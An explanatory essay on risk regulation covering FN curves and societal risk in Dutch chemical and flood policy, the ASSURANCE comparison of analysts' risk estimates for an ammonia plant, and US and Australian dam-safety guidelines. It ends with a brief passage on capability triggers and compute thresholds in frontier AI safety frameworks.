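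An FN line can also be too strict on a plant whose owner has removed the worst accident. Suppose an official finds a plant just tolerable when it has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100. If the official weighs accidents by the square of the number of deaths, each contributes equally to the total harm, since 0.01 × 10² = 1 and 0.0001 × 100² = 1. Eliminating the larger accident would halve that total, so the official should be willing to accept the smaller one twice as often, at 0.02 a year. But an FN line drawn through the original curve would allow only 0.0101.

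Evans and Verlander would replace the line with the expected harm. An analyst multiplies the frequency of each accident by a weight for its size and adds the results, and the decision maker chooses the option with the lowest total. Totals for separate plants can be added together, which removes the inconsistency. A regulator who issues permits would still need to decide what total is too high.

HSE kept using FN curves despite this criticism. O'Donnell's comparison of measures lists no significant disadvantages of the curves and refers to a 1998 paper by Hirst that considers the objection. Single totals also have drawbacks. They don't show whether the danger comes from frequent small accidents or rare disasters, and if large accidents receive extra weight, the result depends heavily on the least certain estimates. Jongejan concedes that FN lines are hard to reconcile with rational choice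 theory but considers them useful for roughly balancing safety and cost.

The mathematical objection is still valid, but its importance depends on the line's legal force. If permits depend on the line alone, companies can exploit its oddities by dividing their sites. An authority that has to consider the whole curve and justify its decision can notice that two neighbouring companies used to be a single company.

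### Deaths from floods and deaths from factories

Dutch policy weighs large death tolls differently for chemical plants and dikes. The limit line for chemical plants gives them more than proportional weight, whereas the cost-benefit analysis for dikes adds the same amount for every death. Jongejan illustrates the difference by valuing a single death at 1 million euros. An accident with 100 deaths then counts as 100 million euros if deaths are weighted proportionally, but as 10 billion if the death toll is squared, as it is for chemical plants. Squaring the death toll for dikes too could make loss of life dominate the calculation and justify much stronger dikes.

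The government could also remove the inconsistency by dropping the extra weight for chemical accidents. Jongejan doubts this would be wise, because the average number of deaths from very rare accidents is usually negligible and is unlikely to reflect the anxiety that a disaster causes. An alternative is to show politicians the cost-benefit result and the FN curve side by side. The societal risk check used for the 2017 flood standards partly did this, but it tightened only six of them.

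Jongejan also criticizes the chemical line for being the same at every site. The cost of reducing risk differs greatly between a filling station and a refinery, so a line that is reasonable for one can be wasteful or too lenient for the other. A former senior official told Jongejan that once the line for filling stations existed, politicians thought they could not defend a less strict one for other plants. Dutch flood standards, by contrast, vary between dike segments, largely according to the costs and benefits of protection. In Jongejan's view, people who demand one societal criterion for all sites are confusing fairness with efficiency.

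Jongejan suggests setting a national limit for each kind of transport and dividing it among the routes. Ideally, a route where extra safety is expensive would receive a larger share. Because those costs are hard to estimate, Jongejan bases each share on the amount of hazardous material carried, counting a tonne of chlorine as much as eight tonnes of LPG. For transport by road, the national limit would be F = 1.5/N², drawn to touch the curve of estimated risks at the time. In an invented network of six routes, the busiest carries 36% of the weighted total and gets a limit of 0.54/N², while the quietest carries 4% and gets 0.06/N².

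This scheme treats the existing level of risk as acceptable, and the amount of material carried on a road is a poor measure of what it would cost to make the road safer. Jongejan offers the scheme mainly to start a debate. Under it, the limit on individual risk would still protect each person beside a busy route.

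## Whether different analysts calculate the same risk

A limit on individual or societal risk treats two plants equally only if the calculated risk does not depend on the analyst. The European Commission has twice helped pay for a test of this, in which separate teams analysed the same ammonia site. Fertiliser plants use large amounts of ammonia, and a burst tank can release a poisonous cloud that drifts far beyond the site.

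The Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, ran the first exercise from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams. The EU's research database, CORDIS, lists a sea terminal, a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, a pipeline and pressurised storage for the exercise. The consultancy Technica planned to run its program SAFETI twice, first quickly with the default settings and then with more data prepared by hand. Another team planned to repeat some of its calculations with boundary conditions the organisers had set for everyone.

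*Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2000) reports that the teams' estimates of the risk varied greatly in the first exercise. It also cites differences of several orders of magnitude in studies of dangerous goods on roads. According to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000), the organisers could not trace the causes of the teams' differences in enough detail. A second exercise, also called ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and aimed to find those causes.

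### Seven teams at one plant

The ASSURANCE teams came from six countries and included Britain's HSE and the Dutch research institute TNO. They received the same documents, visited the plant once and shared the answers to their questions. To keep the plant anonymous, the organisers invented its surroundings and weather. Each team first looked for possible accidents in its own way, then all analysed the same list of 11. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh only counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for it to happen.

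The final report, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), gives every team's estimates. After the first round, the organisers fixed some inputs, such as each pipe's length and hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The last two columns of the table show the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest before and after the recalculation.

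| Accident | Lowest first estimate, per year | Highest first estimate, per year | Ratio at first | Ratio with common inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 4,300 | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 170 | 1,400 | 615 |
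| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Pressurised storage tank bursts | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 77,000 | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 4.3 million | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, most of the disagreement was about the pipe itself. One team considered 100 metres of it, assumed that it was in use for 20 hours a year, and took a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per metre per year:

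100 × 0.0000001 × 20/8,760 = 0.000000023 a year, or about 1 in 44 million.

Another team considered 900 metres in use all year and took twice the failure rate:

900 × 0.0000002 = 0.00018 a year, or about 1 in 5,600.

Once both used 10 metres and 8,000 hours, their results differed only by the factor of two in the failure rate. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the set-up of the exercise, which gave analysts less contact with the plant's staff than they normally have.

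For the truck's unloading arm, by contrast, one team divided the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It could find published failure rates only for the first and had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Excluding this team, the estimates differ by a factor of 40. But the other teams were not necessarily closer to the truth, because causes without published rates, such as a driver pulling away with the hose attached, can still lead to accidents.

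Using common inputs did not always narrow the spread between the teams' estimates. For the truck's tank, the spread grew because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one. According to Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, the remaining spread was basically one to two orders of magnitude except for the truck's tank, the truck's unloading arm and the ship's unloading arm, although they describe the truck's unloading arm as the only exception.

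### Distances, contours and deaths

The teams also calculated the distance at which half an hour's exposure to the gas would kill 1% of people. For a burst pressurised tank in light wind and stable air, their results ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For ammonia spilling from a ship's tank onto water, they ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The teams had little knowledge to draw on for the spill, and their assumptions about how much of the ammonia would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

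A risk contour combines the frequencies and distances of all the accidents. Five teams produced comparable contours, which the organisers converted into circles of the same area:

| Team | Radius of the 1 in 100,000 contour | Radius of the 1 in a million contour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 565 m | 1,325 m |
| 2 | 125 m | 925 m |
| 3 | 1,310 m | 1,676 m |
| 4 | 545 m | 820 m |
| 5 | 530 m | 1,150 m |

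The radius of the outer contour, which is the Dutch limit for new plants, varied by a factor of two, far less than the frequencies did. One reason is that risk falls with distance. If team 1 had multiplied all its frequencies by ten, the radius of its 1 in 100,000 contour would have grown by a factor of 2.3, from 565 to 1,325 metres. But the largest outer contour still encloses four times as much land as the smallest, which matters a great deal in a crowded country.

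Estimates of societal risk differed more. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the teams' FN curves gave between 20 and 2,000 deaths, or between 20 and 200 without the most pessimistic team. The Dutch line allows 10 deaths at that frequency, so every team that calculated societal risk found that the plant exceeded it. But the organisers had deliberately placed many imaginary people close to the plant. For a real plant with fewer neighbours, the same spread could easily put some curves above the line and others below it.

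These results also apply to German-style distances based on a reference accident, since the teams' distances for the burst pressurised tank varied more than their outer risk contours. The operator can be certain of a fixed distance only after the regulator has chosen one calculation and prescribed its result.

### Why the teams disagreed

Some of the uncertainty came from gaps in scientific knowledge, such as how ammonia behaves on water. Lauridsen and colleagues consider the analysts' own choices more important, and rank the definition of the accident above every other cause. Teams made different assumptions about what was nominally the same accident, the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some assumed that the steel tank vanished and released all its contents at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, so that only vapour escaped through the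 damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof would break.

Teams also took different failure rates from the same handbook, or considered different causes of failure. National habits contributed to the differences, because analysts whose regulator prescribes certain models tend to keep using them.

An analyst's own error range gives little indication of how much analysts differ. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team's error range for its own result was much narrower than the spread between teams. A regulator who receives a single report therefore cannot tell how far a second analyst's result would have differed, even if the report's error margins are honest.

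### The Dutch answer: one program and one manual

The Dutch government responded to this problem by prescribing how to calculate the risk. For plants that handle hazardous substances, analysts had to use SAFETI-NL, a Dutch version of Technica's program, together with a manual from RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment. The government prescribed separate methods for pipelines and transport routes.

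This makes permits comparable. If Dutch rules had applied to the ASSURANCE plant, the five contours would have been much closer together, and the owner could not have gained by choosing the consultant with the most favourable model. Two filling stations with the same tanks, deliveries and surroundings get the same contour, even if they are in different municipalities.

Prescribing a program cannot remove all differences, because people still have to enter a description of the plant. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes a more recent comparison of ammonia models, which ranged from simple charts to detailed airflow simulations. Several teams used the same model, and in most cases their predictions still differed.

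Prescribing the calculation also does not ensure that the result is correct. If the prescribed frequency of a bursting tank is ten times too high, every risk contour that depends on it is too wide, and no individual analyst is allowed to correct it. Consistency can make such an error harder to notice, because no analyst gets a different result.

A uniform method also has to leave out many differences between plants. Two of the ASSURANCE teams used only general failure rates and ignored the plant's own data and measures that would limit a release. If the owner of a filling station installs a better emergency valve that the prescribed method does not include, the station becomes safer, but the risk contour stays where it was, so the owner gets no extra building land or easier permit. The authorities can add a measure to the method, as they did with heat-resistant coatings on LPG trucks, but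 each change has to wait for whoever maintains the method.

Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2014), in *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning*, tested the prescribed method on an LPG filling station. They looked at accidents in which a tank of liquefied gas bursts, often because a fire has heated it, and the liquid boils and expands almost at once. Such accidents strongly influence Dutch decisions about building near filling stations. They found several serious deficiencies in how the method modelled these accidents, and concluded that the method did not reliably show how safe an installation was or how to make it safer.

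Their second conclusion is more damaging, because a regulator could accept a wrong absolute number if the method still showed which measures would help. Van Xanten and colleagues recommended that authorities consider other safety information alongside individual and societal risk. In the longer term, they wanted a more thorough change of Dutch practice. A single case study cannot show that the method performs equally badly for other substances and accidents, although LPG filling stations are among the most common sites to which it applies.

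### From curves to attention areas

To justify new buildings near a hazardous site, local officials had to compare the FN curves with and without the buildings. *Societal Risk and Urban Land Use Planning* (Geerts, Heitink and colleagues, 2016) reports that officials found the curve too abstract and often presented it without weighing the risk against the plan's benefits. The curve also came too late to help developers choose a location. Fewer than 5% of the curves exceeded the Dutch reference line, so the line seldom forced a discussion.

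Geerts and colleagues, two of whom worked at RIVM, proposed translating the FN curve into zones on a map. A calculation for an LPG filling station includes more than ten accidents, but only a few can kill many people. For each of these, the analyst finds the distance at which damage to buildings falls from severe to moderate, because people indoors are reasonably safe beyond it. Several of the distances are nearly the same, so two zones are enough. The first extends 100 metres and is based on a storage tank rupturing and its gas cloud exploding. The second extends 155 metres and is based on a truck bursting. Together they approximate the FN curve fairly well. A council could then limit the number of people in each zone, and builders would know the limit in advance.

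The Environment Act of 2024 took a similar direction by introducing *attention areas* for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. Their boundaries depend on physical effects such as heat, pressure or the concentration of poison, rather than on how likely an accident is. It is much easier for an official to explain to a resident that a fire could reach a certain street than to explain why a curve has moved from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 2 million at 40 deaths.

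Attention areas are drawn without estimating how often an accident will happen, which the ASSURANCE teams generally disagreed about most, but they still require a calculated distance. Geerts and colleagues think the exact edge of a zone matters little, because it reflects an agreement among experts about uncertain models. This is reasonable if officials use the edge only to decide where to start thinking about safety. But if building were forbidden inside the zone, a landowner five metres inside the edge would have good reason to question the model.

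Another objection to using societal risk to judge individual buildings is practical. In *The (non)sense of the Societal Risk from the Risk Source*, Schaerlaekens and Derbaix (2022), of the Flemish government, compare a limit on a plant's societal risk to a bucket. Each new building near the plant adds some risk, and the one that would make the bucket overflow is refused, however useful it is and however little risk it adds. Developers then have a reason to build quickly, before others use up the remaining space. Flanders has applied a societal risk line as a hard limit since 2006. Schaerlaekens and Derbaix consider such a limit excellent for deciding where a new plant can go, but much less suitable for deciding whether a school can open near an old one.

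### Why flood law went the other way

While chemical policy was turning towards physical effects, Dutch flood law replaced its design water levels with calculated flood probabilities. Both changes make sense if the two fields face different decisions. Flood managers need to know which of many dikes to strengthen first, and they have specialists and years to work it out. A municipality that receives a building plan mainly needs to know whether an accident could reach the site and whether the people there could escape.

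The two fields also dealt differently with doubtful numbers. After the first round of dike assessments gave implausible results, the guidance for flood managers put more weight on local evidence and judgement. This can make the estimate more accurate, but it makes two managers less likely to reach the same answer for the same dike. The prescribed chemical method makes analysts more likely to agree, but its estimates can be less accurate.

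### Ranking options and passing sites

Critics of quantitative risk analysis sometimes say its estimates are too uncertain to regulate by. The ASSURANCE results support this if each operator may choose its own analyst and method and the regulator then applies a strict limit to the result. They do not show that regulators would do better without risk estimates, since the distances calculated for single accidents were just as inconsistent. The seventh team's simpler method did not solve the problem either. It counted barriers without accounting for their strength, and so ranked a bursting truck tank as one of the two most likely accidents, although the other six teams had rated it one of the least likely.

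A more moderate claim is that risk estimates are good enough to rank options but not to pass or fail a site. The evidence that they can rank options is fairly good. With common inputs, all six teams that estimated frequencies ranked the ship's unloading arm first among the 11 accidents, though their estimates for it differed by a factor of 615. Errors that affect every option equally cancel out when options are compared. If an analyst overestimates the failure rate of pipes by a factor of ten, a plan with half as much pipe still has half the estimated risk of a pipe failure.

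But errors do not cancel when the options differ in the thing that is uncertain. Suppose the plant's owner wants to know whether ammonia is safer in the refrigerated tank or in the pressurised ones. Five teams estimated how often both kinds would burst. Four considered a pressurised tank more likely to burst, by factors of 2, 25, 100 and 260, and the fifth considered it slightly less likely. The teams disagreed partly because they defined a rupture differently. The owner could take some guidance from the majority's ranking, but could not use these ratios to calculate how much it would be worth paying to replace one kind of tank with the other.

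The second half of the claim is too strong. If someone had wanted to build a house 1,200 metres from the ASSURANCE plant, two teams would have placed it inside the 1 in a million contour and three outside, so the permit would have depended on which team did the analysis. All five teams' estimates would have led to refusal at 600 metres and approval at 2 kilometres. These comparisons treat each contour as a circle. The estimates could decide cases where all the teams agreed, but between about 800 and 1,700 metres the regulator would have to prescribe a method, ask for more evidence or make the decision on other grounds.

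## Using a risk number as a guideline: dam safety

American dam agencies compare a dam's calculated risk with a published number, then argue in writing for or against action. Because risk estimates are uncertain, the agencies can decide against what the comparison alone would suggest if they have good reasons. They adopted this approach after decades of relying on fixed standards.

### The largest possible flood

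Dam regulators in the United States class dams by the harm a failure would do, however unlikely the failure is. A dam is "high hazard" if its failure would probably kill at least one person. In 2018 about 17% of the country's 91,000 dams were in this class. The class determines how large a flood the spillway, which carries surplus water past the dam, must handle. The required size has ranged from a flood expected once in 100 years, for some of the least dangerous dams, to the *probable maximum flood*, the largest that engineers think physically possible at the site, for the most dangerous.

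The engineer calculated the flood the dam had to withstand and got a definite answer on whether the spillway could handle it. Nobody had to estimate how often such a flood occurs or how many people it would kill, and an owner could not argue that the flood was too unlikely to prepare for. Engineers largely agreed on these criteria and on similar ones for slope stability. In normal operation, for example, a slope had to be 1.5 times as strong as the forces pushing it down.

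Owners with many old dams had trouble using the standards to decide what to repair first. *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies* (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020) explains that the standards classed a dam only as safe or unsafe. A spillway that could pass 90% of the maximum flood failed the test, and so did one that could pass 30%. A dam whose failure might kill one person usually had to meet the same requirements as a dam whose failure could kill thousands.

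The flood standard also did not cover failures that happen without a flood, mainly internal erosion by seeping water. Engineers disagreed about how much seepage was safe. Some took clear water as a sign that no soil was moving, although erosion can stop and start again. In practice, they relied on experience to judge seepage rather than on calculations like those they used for spillways.

Teton Dam, which failed in 1976, belonged to the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns 360 of the more dangerous dams and dikes in the western states. Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) trace the disaster to a late design change. Tests had shown that the cracked rock under the dam would need a great deal of grout, a cement mixture that seals cracks. To use less grout, the designers dug out much of the broken rock and filled the trenches with compacted soil. This put soil that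 could wash away directly against open cracks, a danger that a larger spillway would not have reduced. Nobody immediately saw the danger because the trenches looked like a type that Reclamation had often built.

### Three sets of numbers

Reclamation began estimating the risk of individual dams in the 1990s and published its first guideline values in 1997. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), which has 715 dams in its safety programme, followed in the 2000s. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2023) set no technical standards for either agency, so each chooses its own values. In Australia the main guidance comes from ANCOLD, the national committee on large dams. The ANCOLD values below are from its 2003 guidelines, which it replaced with a new edition in 2022.

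| Yearly values for existing dams | Reclamation (2022) | USACE (2014) | ANCOLD (2003) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To protect each person | Failure probability of 1 in 10,000 | Individual risk and failure probability of 1 in 10,000 | Individual risk of 1 in 10,000 |
| To prevent large death tolls | 0.001 expected deaths | 0.001 expected deaths, and a line on the FN graph | A line on the FN graph |
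| At very low probabilities | The guideline never falls below 1 in a million | Special care below 1 in a million if more than 1,000 could die | The line never falls below 1 in 100,000 |

ANCOLD's values were ten times stricter for new dams and major enlargements than for existing dams. Reclamation uses the dam's failure probability in place of individual risk, which in effect assumes that someone is always in the path of the water and would die.

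The line on the FN graph allows accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 10,000 years, and the permitted frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in deaths. At 50 deaths, the line is ten times stricter than HSE's value for major industrial sites. At 100 deaths, it is a hundred times more lenient than the Dutch line for chemical plants, which falls more steeply.

The 1 in 10,000 figure matches HSE's limit for members of the public, and according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), HSE's framework was the basis for much of the world's dam guidance. In 2022 Reclamation offered a new justification meant to convince people with no background in decision theory. About 0.9% of Americans died in 2019, which is 90 times the guideline value. Living below a dam that meets the guideline would therefore add little to an average person's risk of death. The average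 includes the very old, but according to Reclamation's 2019 guide, the guideline value is below the risk of death at every age.

ANCOLD reached the same number by a different argument. Nielsen and Buckman, writing about dams in Queensland, quote its principle that the risk from a dam "should be close to the average background risk of the population". That principle is hard to reconcile with Reclamation's comparison unless the two organizations mean different things by background risk. Dam engineers seem to agree more on the number than on any single argument for it.

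The guideline is also close to the rate at which ordinary dams fail. Two studies from the 1980s estimated the historical failure rate of American dams at 1.4 and 2.6 in 10,000 a year, and later work estimated it at about 0.8 in 10,000 for dams that had survived their first five years. If an agency owned a hundred dams that exactly met the guideline, on average one would fail every century.

Without the floor at 1 in a million, a dam that could kill 10,000 people would need a failure probability of 1 in 10 million. Reclamation argues that work on such dams would then compete for money with work on dams that are far more likely to fail and often easier to fix. ANCOLD thought its floor marked the lowest risk that engineers could realistically assure. The guideline therefore stops getting stricter where the possible disasters are largest. France and colleagues recommended that the agencies review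 these floors.

### From a story to a probability

A risk analysis at Reclamation starts with a written account of one way in which the dam could fail, called a *potential failure mode*. The account has to run from normal operation to the uncontrolled release of the reservoir, and to name the places where each step would happen. The team then splits it into events and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. For internal erosion, the estimates might be:

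- Erosion begins in a given year: 0.01.
- No layer of sand or gravel stops the soil from washing out: 0.3.
- The eroded channel stays open and grows through the dam: 0.2.
- Emergency repairs fail: 0.1.

The yearly probability of failure is then

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000.

Specialists calculate the frequency of floods and earthquakes beforehand. There are seldom enough comparable failures to calculate how likely the dam is to respond in a particular way, so experts meet to estimate it. They usually start from even odds or a known frequency, then raise or lower the estimate as they list the evidence for and against.

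Reclamation accepts that these probabilities are judgements, and considers an error of a factor of two or three harmless because the number is only part of the case. But errors multiply along the chain of probabilities. If the experts put each of the last three at half its true value, the result is one-eighth of its true value.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. Reclamation's method uses the severity of the flood and the warning time to estimate the share of people who would die. It is based on about 60 past floods and dam failures, none of which involved the sudden flooding of a very large city.

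### Two charts that look alike

Reclamation plots each failure mode as a point on an *f-N chart*, with its yearly probability f on the vertical axis and its death toll N on the horizontal axis. An FN curve is cumulative. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria* describes FN curves as more widely used than f-N charts where dam authorities consider risk explicitly. USACE uses both.

The f-N chart shows which failure mode contributes most of the risk, which helps an owner choose a repair. But it can hide the worst outcomes, because each point shows an average death toll. In one of Reclamation's worked examples, a failure mode kills either 34 or 225 people, depending on how events unfold, but the chart shows it as a single point at 43 deaths. An FN curve shows the 225 deaths but not which failure mode caused them.

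France and colleagues warn that decision makers may confuse the two charts, which look identical but are fundamentally different. The agencies' specialists also had difficulty with them. The reviewers printed a corrected version of an FN curve from the manual that Reclamation and USACE share.

### One dam on both charts

Suppose that a dam can fail through the internal erosion described above, or because an extreme flood flows over the top.

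| | Failure probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal erosion | 6 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0009 |
| Overtopping | 0.2 in 100,000 | 400 | 0.0008 |
| Whole dam | 6.2 in 100,000 | | 0.0017 |
| Reclamation's guideline | 10 in 100,000 | | 0.001 |

Each failure mode on its own is below the guideline of 0.001 expected deaths, but together they total 0.0017, which exceeds it by 70%. The death toll would depend on how the dam failed, so Reclamation does not judge a dam by its average number of deaths per failure. For this dam, that average is 27 (0.0017 divided by the failure probability), but no failure would kill 27 people.

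The dam is within the limit line on the FN chart, although it exceeds the limit on expected deaths. The yearly probability of at least 15 deaths is 6.2 in 100,000, below the limit of 6.7 in 100,000. The yearly probability of at least 400 deaths is 2 in a million, below the limit of 2.5 in a million. The results differ because the FN limit applies to each death toll separately, while the other limit applies to the sum of expected deaths from both failure modes.

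The team also has to show how uncertain the result is. Suppose it knows little about the soil under the dam and thinks the probability of failure by erosion could be anywhere from 1 to 20 in 100,000. The failure probability of the whole dam then ranges from 1.2 to 20.2 in 100,000, and the expected deaths range from 0.00095 to 0.0038 a year, so both ranges extend from below the guideline to above it.

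Until 2022, Reclamation's software calculated such a range by adding up the lower and upper estimates for each failure mode. Reclamation stopped this partly because the sum of several pessimistic estimates is not an equally pessimistic estimate of the total. Staff also treated the range as objective science and hesitated to change it even when it did not match what they knew. The team now chooses the range and has to defend it.

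The next step depends on what Reclamation calls *confidence*, which is high if new information is unlikely to move the best estimate across the guideline. An estimate with a very wide range can therefore deserve high confidence, as long as the whole range is above the guideline. In this example confidence is low because a few boreholes could change the conclusion, so the team would recommend drilling before rebuilding anything.

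If the drilling showed that the soil erodes easily, the owner could add a filter, a layer of sand that lets water through but holds the soil back. A filter that eliminated the erosion risk would cut the failure probability by 97%, but overtopping would still cause 0.0008 expected deaths a year, just within the guideline. Reclamation's rule of thumb is to reduce a repaired dam's risk to a tenth of the guideline, to allow for new houses downstream and later increases in the estimated floods. Meeting this target would also require a larger spillway. Reclamation can accept a higher risk if the extra safety would more than double the cost and the money could do more at another dam.

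If the spillway could not pass the probable maximum flood, the old standard would have required a larger one immediately. Enlarging it would have cut expected deaths by almost half, but the dam would have remained nearly as likely to fail.

### Why the numbers are guidelines

Reclamation recognised in the early 1990s that its estimates would not be precise enough to compare with a strict limit. It therefore avoids the word "tolerable" and says that the justification for action increases as the risk rises above the guideline. USACE has adopted HSE's terms "unacceptable" and "tolerable", which sound more like regulation, but it also treats its numbers as guidelines.

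The decision rests on a *dam safety case*, a written argument that reconciles the risk estimate with the dam's design, condition and behaviour. The safety case can justify leaving a dam alone even if the estimate is above the guideline, or acting even if it is below. In the example, a team could cite seepage that has been steady for fifty years or has recently doubled, and either fact could matter more than the 70% excess.

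Using a risk number as a guideline avoids the false precision of a bright line, but it gives the agency a lot of freedom. Reclamation and USACE regulate themselves, so no outside authority can reject a weak argument. At Reclamation, the technical team proposes the decision, and the agency's guidelines call for information that is "definitive, rather than balanced", so senior officials could receive a strong case for one option without an equally strong case for the others. Review by a separate advisory team is meant to guard against this.

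Reclamation also limits how its designers can use risk estimates. They start from ordinary design standards and use risk analysis to find where a dam needs more protection. They may not leave out a standard feature to save money just because the estimated risk would remain below the guideline. USACE's *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022), which applied until October 2024, was more flexible and allowed a safety factor below the usual minimum if a risk assessment supported it and senior safety officers agreed.

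### Reducing risk below the guideline

A dam that meets the guideline may still be worth improving, and the agencies use ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to decide when. Until 2022, Reclamation applied ALARP mainly to dams whose failure had a probability below 1 in a million but could kill more than 1,000 people. It now applies ALARP everywhere on the chart. Once the main case is complete, the team looks for further measures that are worthwhile and not too expensive. Rebuilding a whole spillway to lower the failure probability from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million would not qualify.

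The British duty to reduce risk is stronger, since Reclamation describes ALARP only as an "opportunity" for its teams to recommend further risk reduction. In 2020, France and colleagues found no evidence that the American agencies applied ALARP consistently and in detail.

They suggested looking at recent Australian practice, in which some engineers start with the safety features a new dam would have and ask whether the old dam could have them too. The engineers consider whether the work is physically possible, whether it would endanger people during construction, and what it would cost compared with the lives it might save. If a failure would cause great public alarm, they give more weight to matching the new dam than to the cost. A fixed standard is thus again the starting point for deciding how far to reduce the risk.

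### Deciding how fast to act

After the team has made its case, Reclamation gives each dam a priority from 1 (immediate) to 5 (low). At priority 1, there is typically direct evidence, under ordinary operation, of a condition that could lead to failure, and high confidence in the estimate. A dam at priority 5 has a low risk, and further study is unlikely to change that.

The hypothetical dam would probably start at priority 4, because its risk is near the guideline and confidence is low. If drilling confirmed that the soil erodes easily, the dam could move to priority 3, since erosion can occur at ordinary water levels. New signs of soil movement could raise its urgency further, even if nobody recalculated the probability.

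Repairs can take years, so the owner may need interim measures. At this dam, workers could watch the seepage more closely and keep sand and gravel on site for an emergency. Keeping the reservoir lower would often be the most effective measure, but it would leave less water for the people who depend on it.

Reclamation also uses the priorities to correct for differences between teams. It does not expect estimates for different dams to be fully consistent, so it does not rank the dams by calculated risk alone. The teams that analysed the same ammonia plant in Europe showed how far such estimates can differ.

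### When a regulator uses the numbers

FERC supervises dams that it does not own, and its wording is stricter. If the individual risk is above 1 in 10,000 a year, the owner should reduce it whatever the cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. If the risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, it is intolerable unless the owner has satisfied ALARP. Few dams were subject to these rules in 2020, because owners could keep to the older fixed standards. FERC regulated more than 1,000 of the more dangerous dams, but owners had completed only two trial analyses, with ten more under way.

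New South Wales went further in 2006, when its dam regulator, the Dams Safety Committee, made it a long-term requirement that societal risk be below ANCOLD's line and as far below it as the ALARP principle demanded. Its policy limited individual risk to 1 in 10,000 a year for existing dams and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. The policy still left room for judgement in extreme cases. If a dam could kill more than 1,000 people but had an estimated failure probability below 1 in a million, the committee would review the case itself, because it had little confidence in any estimate below 1 in 100,000.

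### The 2020 review

The US Congress ordered an independent review of Reclamation, USACE and FERC after the near-disaster at Oroville Dam in 2017. The five reviewers, from the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, included Jongejan, who has also studied societal risk in Dutch chemical policy. They concluded that the agencies were moving in the right direction and that risk analysis had helped Reclamation and USACE decide which dams to repair first.

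France and colleagues had a more fundamental criticism of the guideline values, which they call agency policy rather than public policy. The agencies had compared the values carefully with foreign practice and everyday risks, but no public or political process had approved them. In its 2022 guidelines, Reclamation acknowledges a similar limitation and makes no claim about how much risk society should be willing to bear. In Dutch flood protection, by contrast, parliament passed the probabilities into law.

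The reviewers asked the agencies to reconsider public access to maps of the land that a dam failure would flood, because without these maps, people downstream may not know that they have an interest in the dam's safety.

The reviewers also recommended basing the probabilities on records of past failures and near misses wherever possible, and using stricter methods for questioning experts. They asked the agencies to pay more attention to human error, ageing equipment and failures that tend to happen together. For example, an analysis that treats the failures of two spillway gates as independent will understate the chance that both jam in the same earthquake.

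### Oroville

In February 2017, floodwater wrecked the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California and eroded the hillside below the emergency spillway. The dam held, but more than 180,000 people had to leave their homes, and rebuilding cost over $1 billion.

The kind of risk analysis Reclamation then used would have left out what happened at Oroville, however well the team estimated probabilities. It included only failure modes that ended in a breach that released the reservoir. Severe damage without a breach would have added nothing to the estimated failure probability or the expected deaths, so a dam could meet the guidelines for both even if such damage could force a whole region to evacuate.

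Reclamation responded by having its teams also look for *dam safety incidents*, which are unlikely to kill people directly but are visible and unusual enough to cause public alarm, serious economic or environmental damage, or trouble for the agency. An incident is usually more likely than a breach because fewer things have to go wrong. Some sequences that earlier teams had ruled out as failures could therefore count as plausible incidents.

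The definition leaves room for disagreement about what counts as serious. Reclamation welcomes this because different teams will notice different threats over the years. That makes sense when the goal is to find threats, but the variation would be a problem if a permit depended on the result.

Teams place each incident on a grid of four probability classes and four cost classes, and examine more closely those that are both likely and expensive. Reclamation has not set a guideline value for incidents. It recommends practicable precautions and accepts that it will sometimes have to pay for damage.

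## Writing capability triggers for frontier AI

Unlike dam agencies, the companies that build frontier AI mostly rely on capability triggers instead of risk numbers. They publish these triggers, and what they will do when a model reaches one, in safety frameworks, which some governments now require by law. All the leading developers have a trigger for help with biological weapons, so it is a convenient example to follow from its wording to a model's release.

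### Compute, capability and outcome

Regulators can also base duties on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". A developer can work out this figure before training starts, and there is little room for dispute about whether a model crosses the threshold.

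But training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning can give models new abilities with less training than before. Users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools, which requires no more training. Both laws therefore use computation mainly to decide which developers have duties, not which safeguards a model needs.

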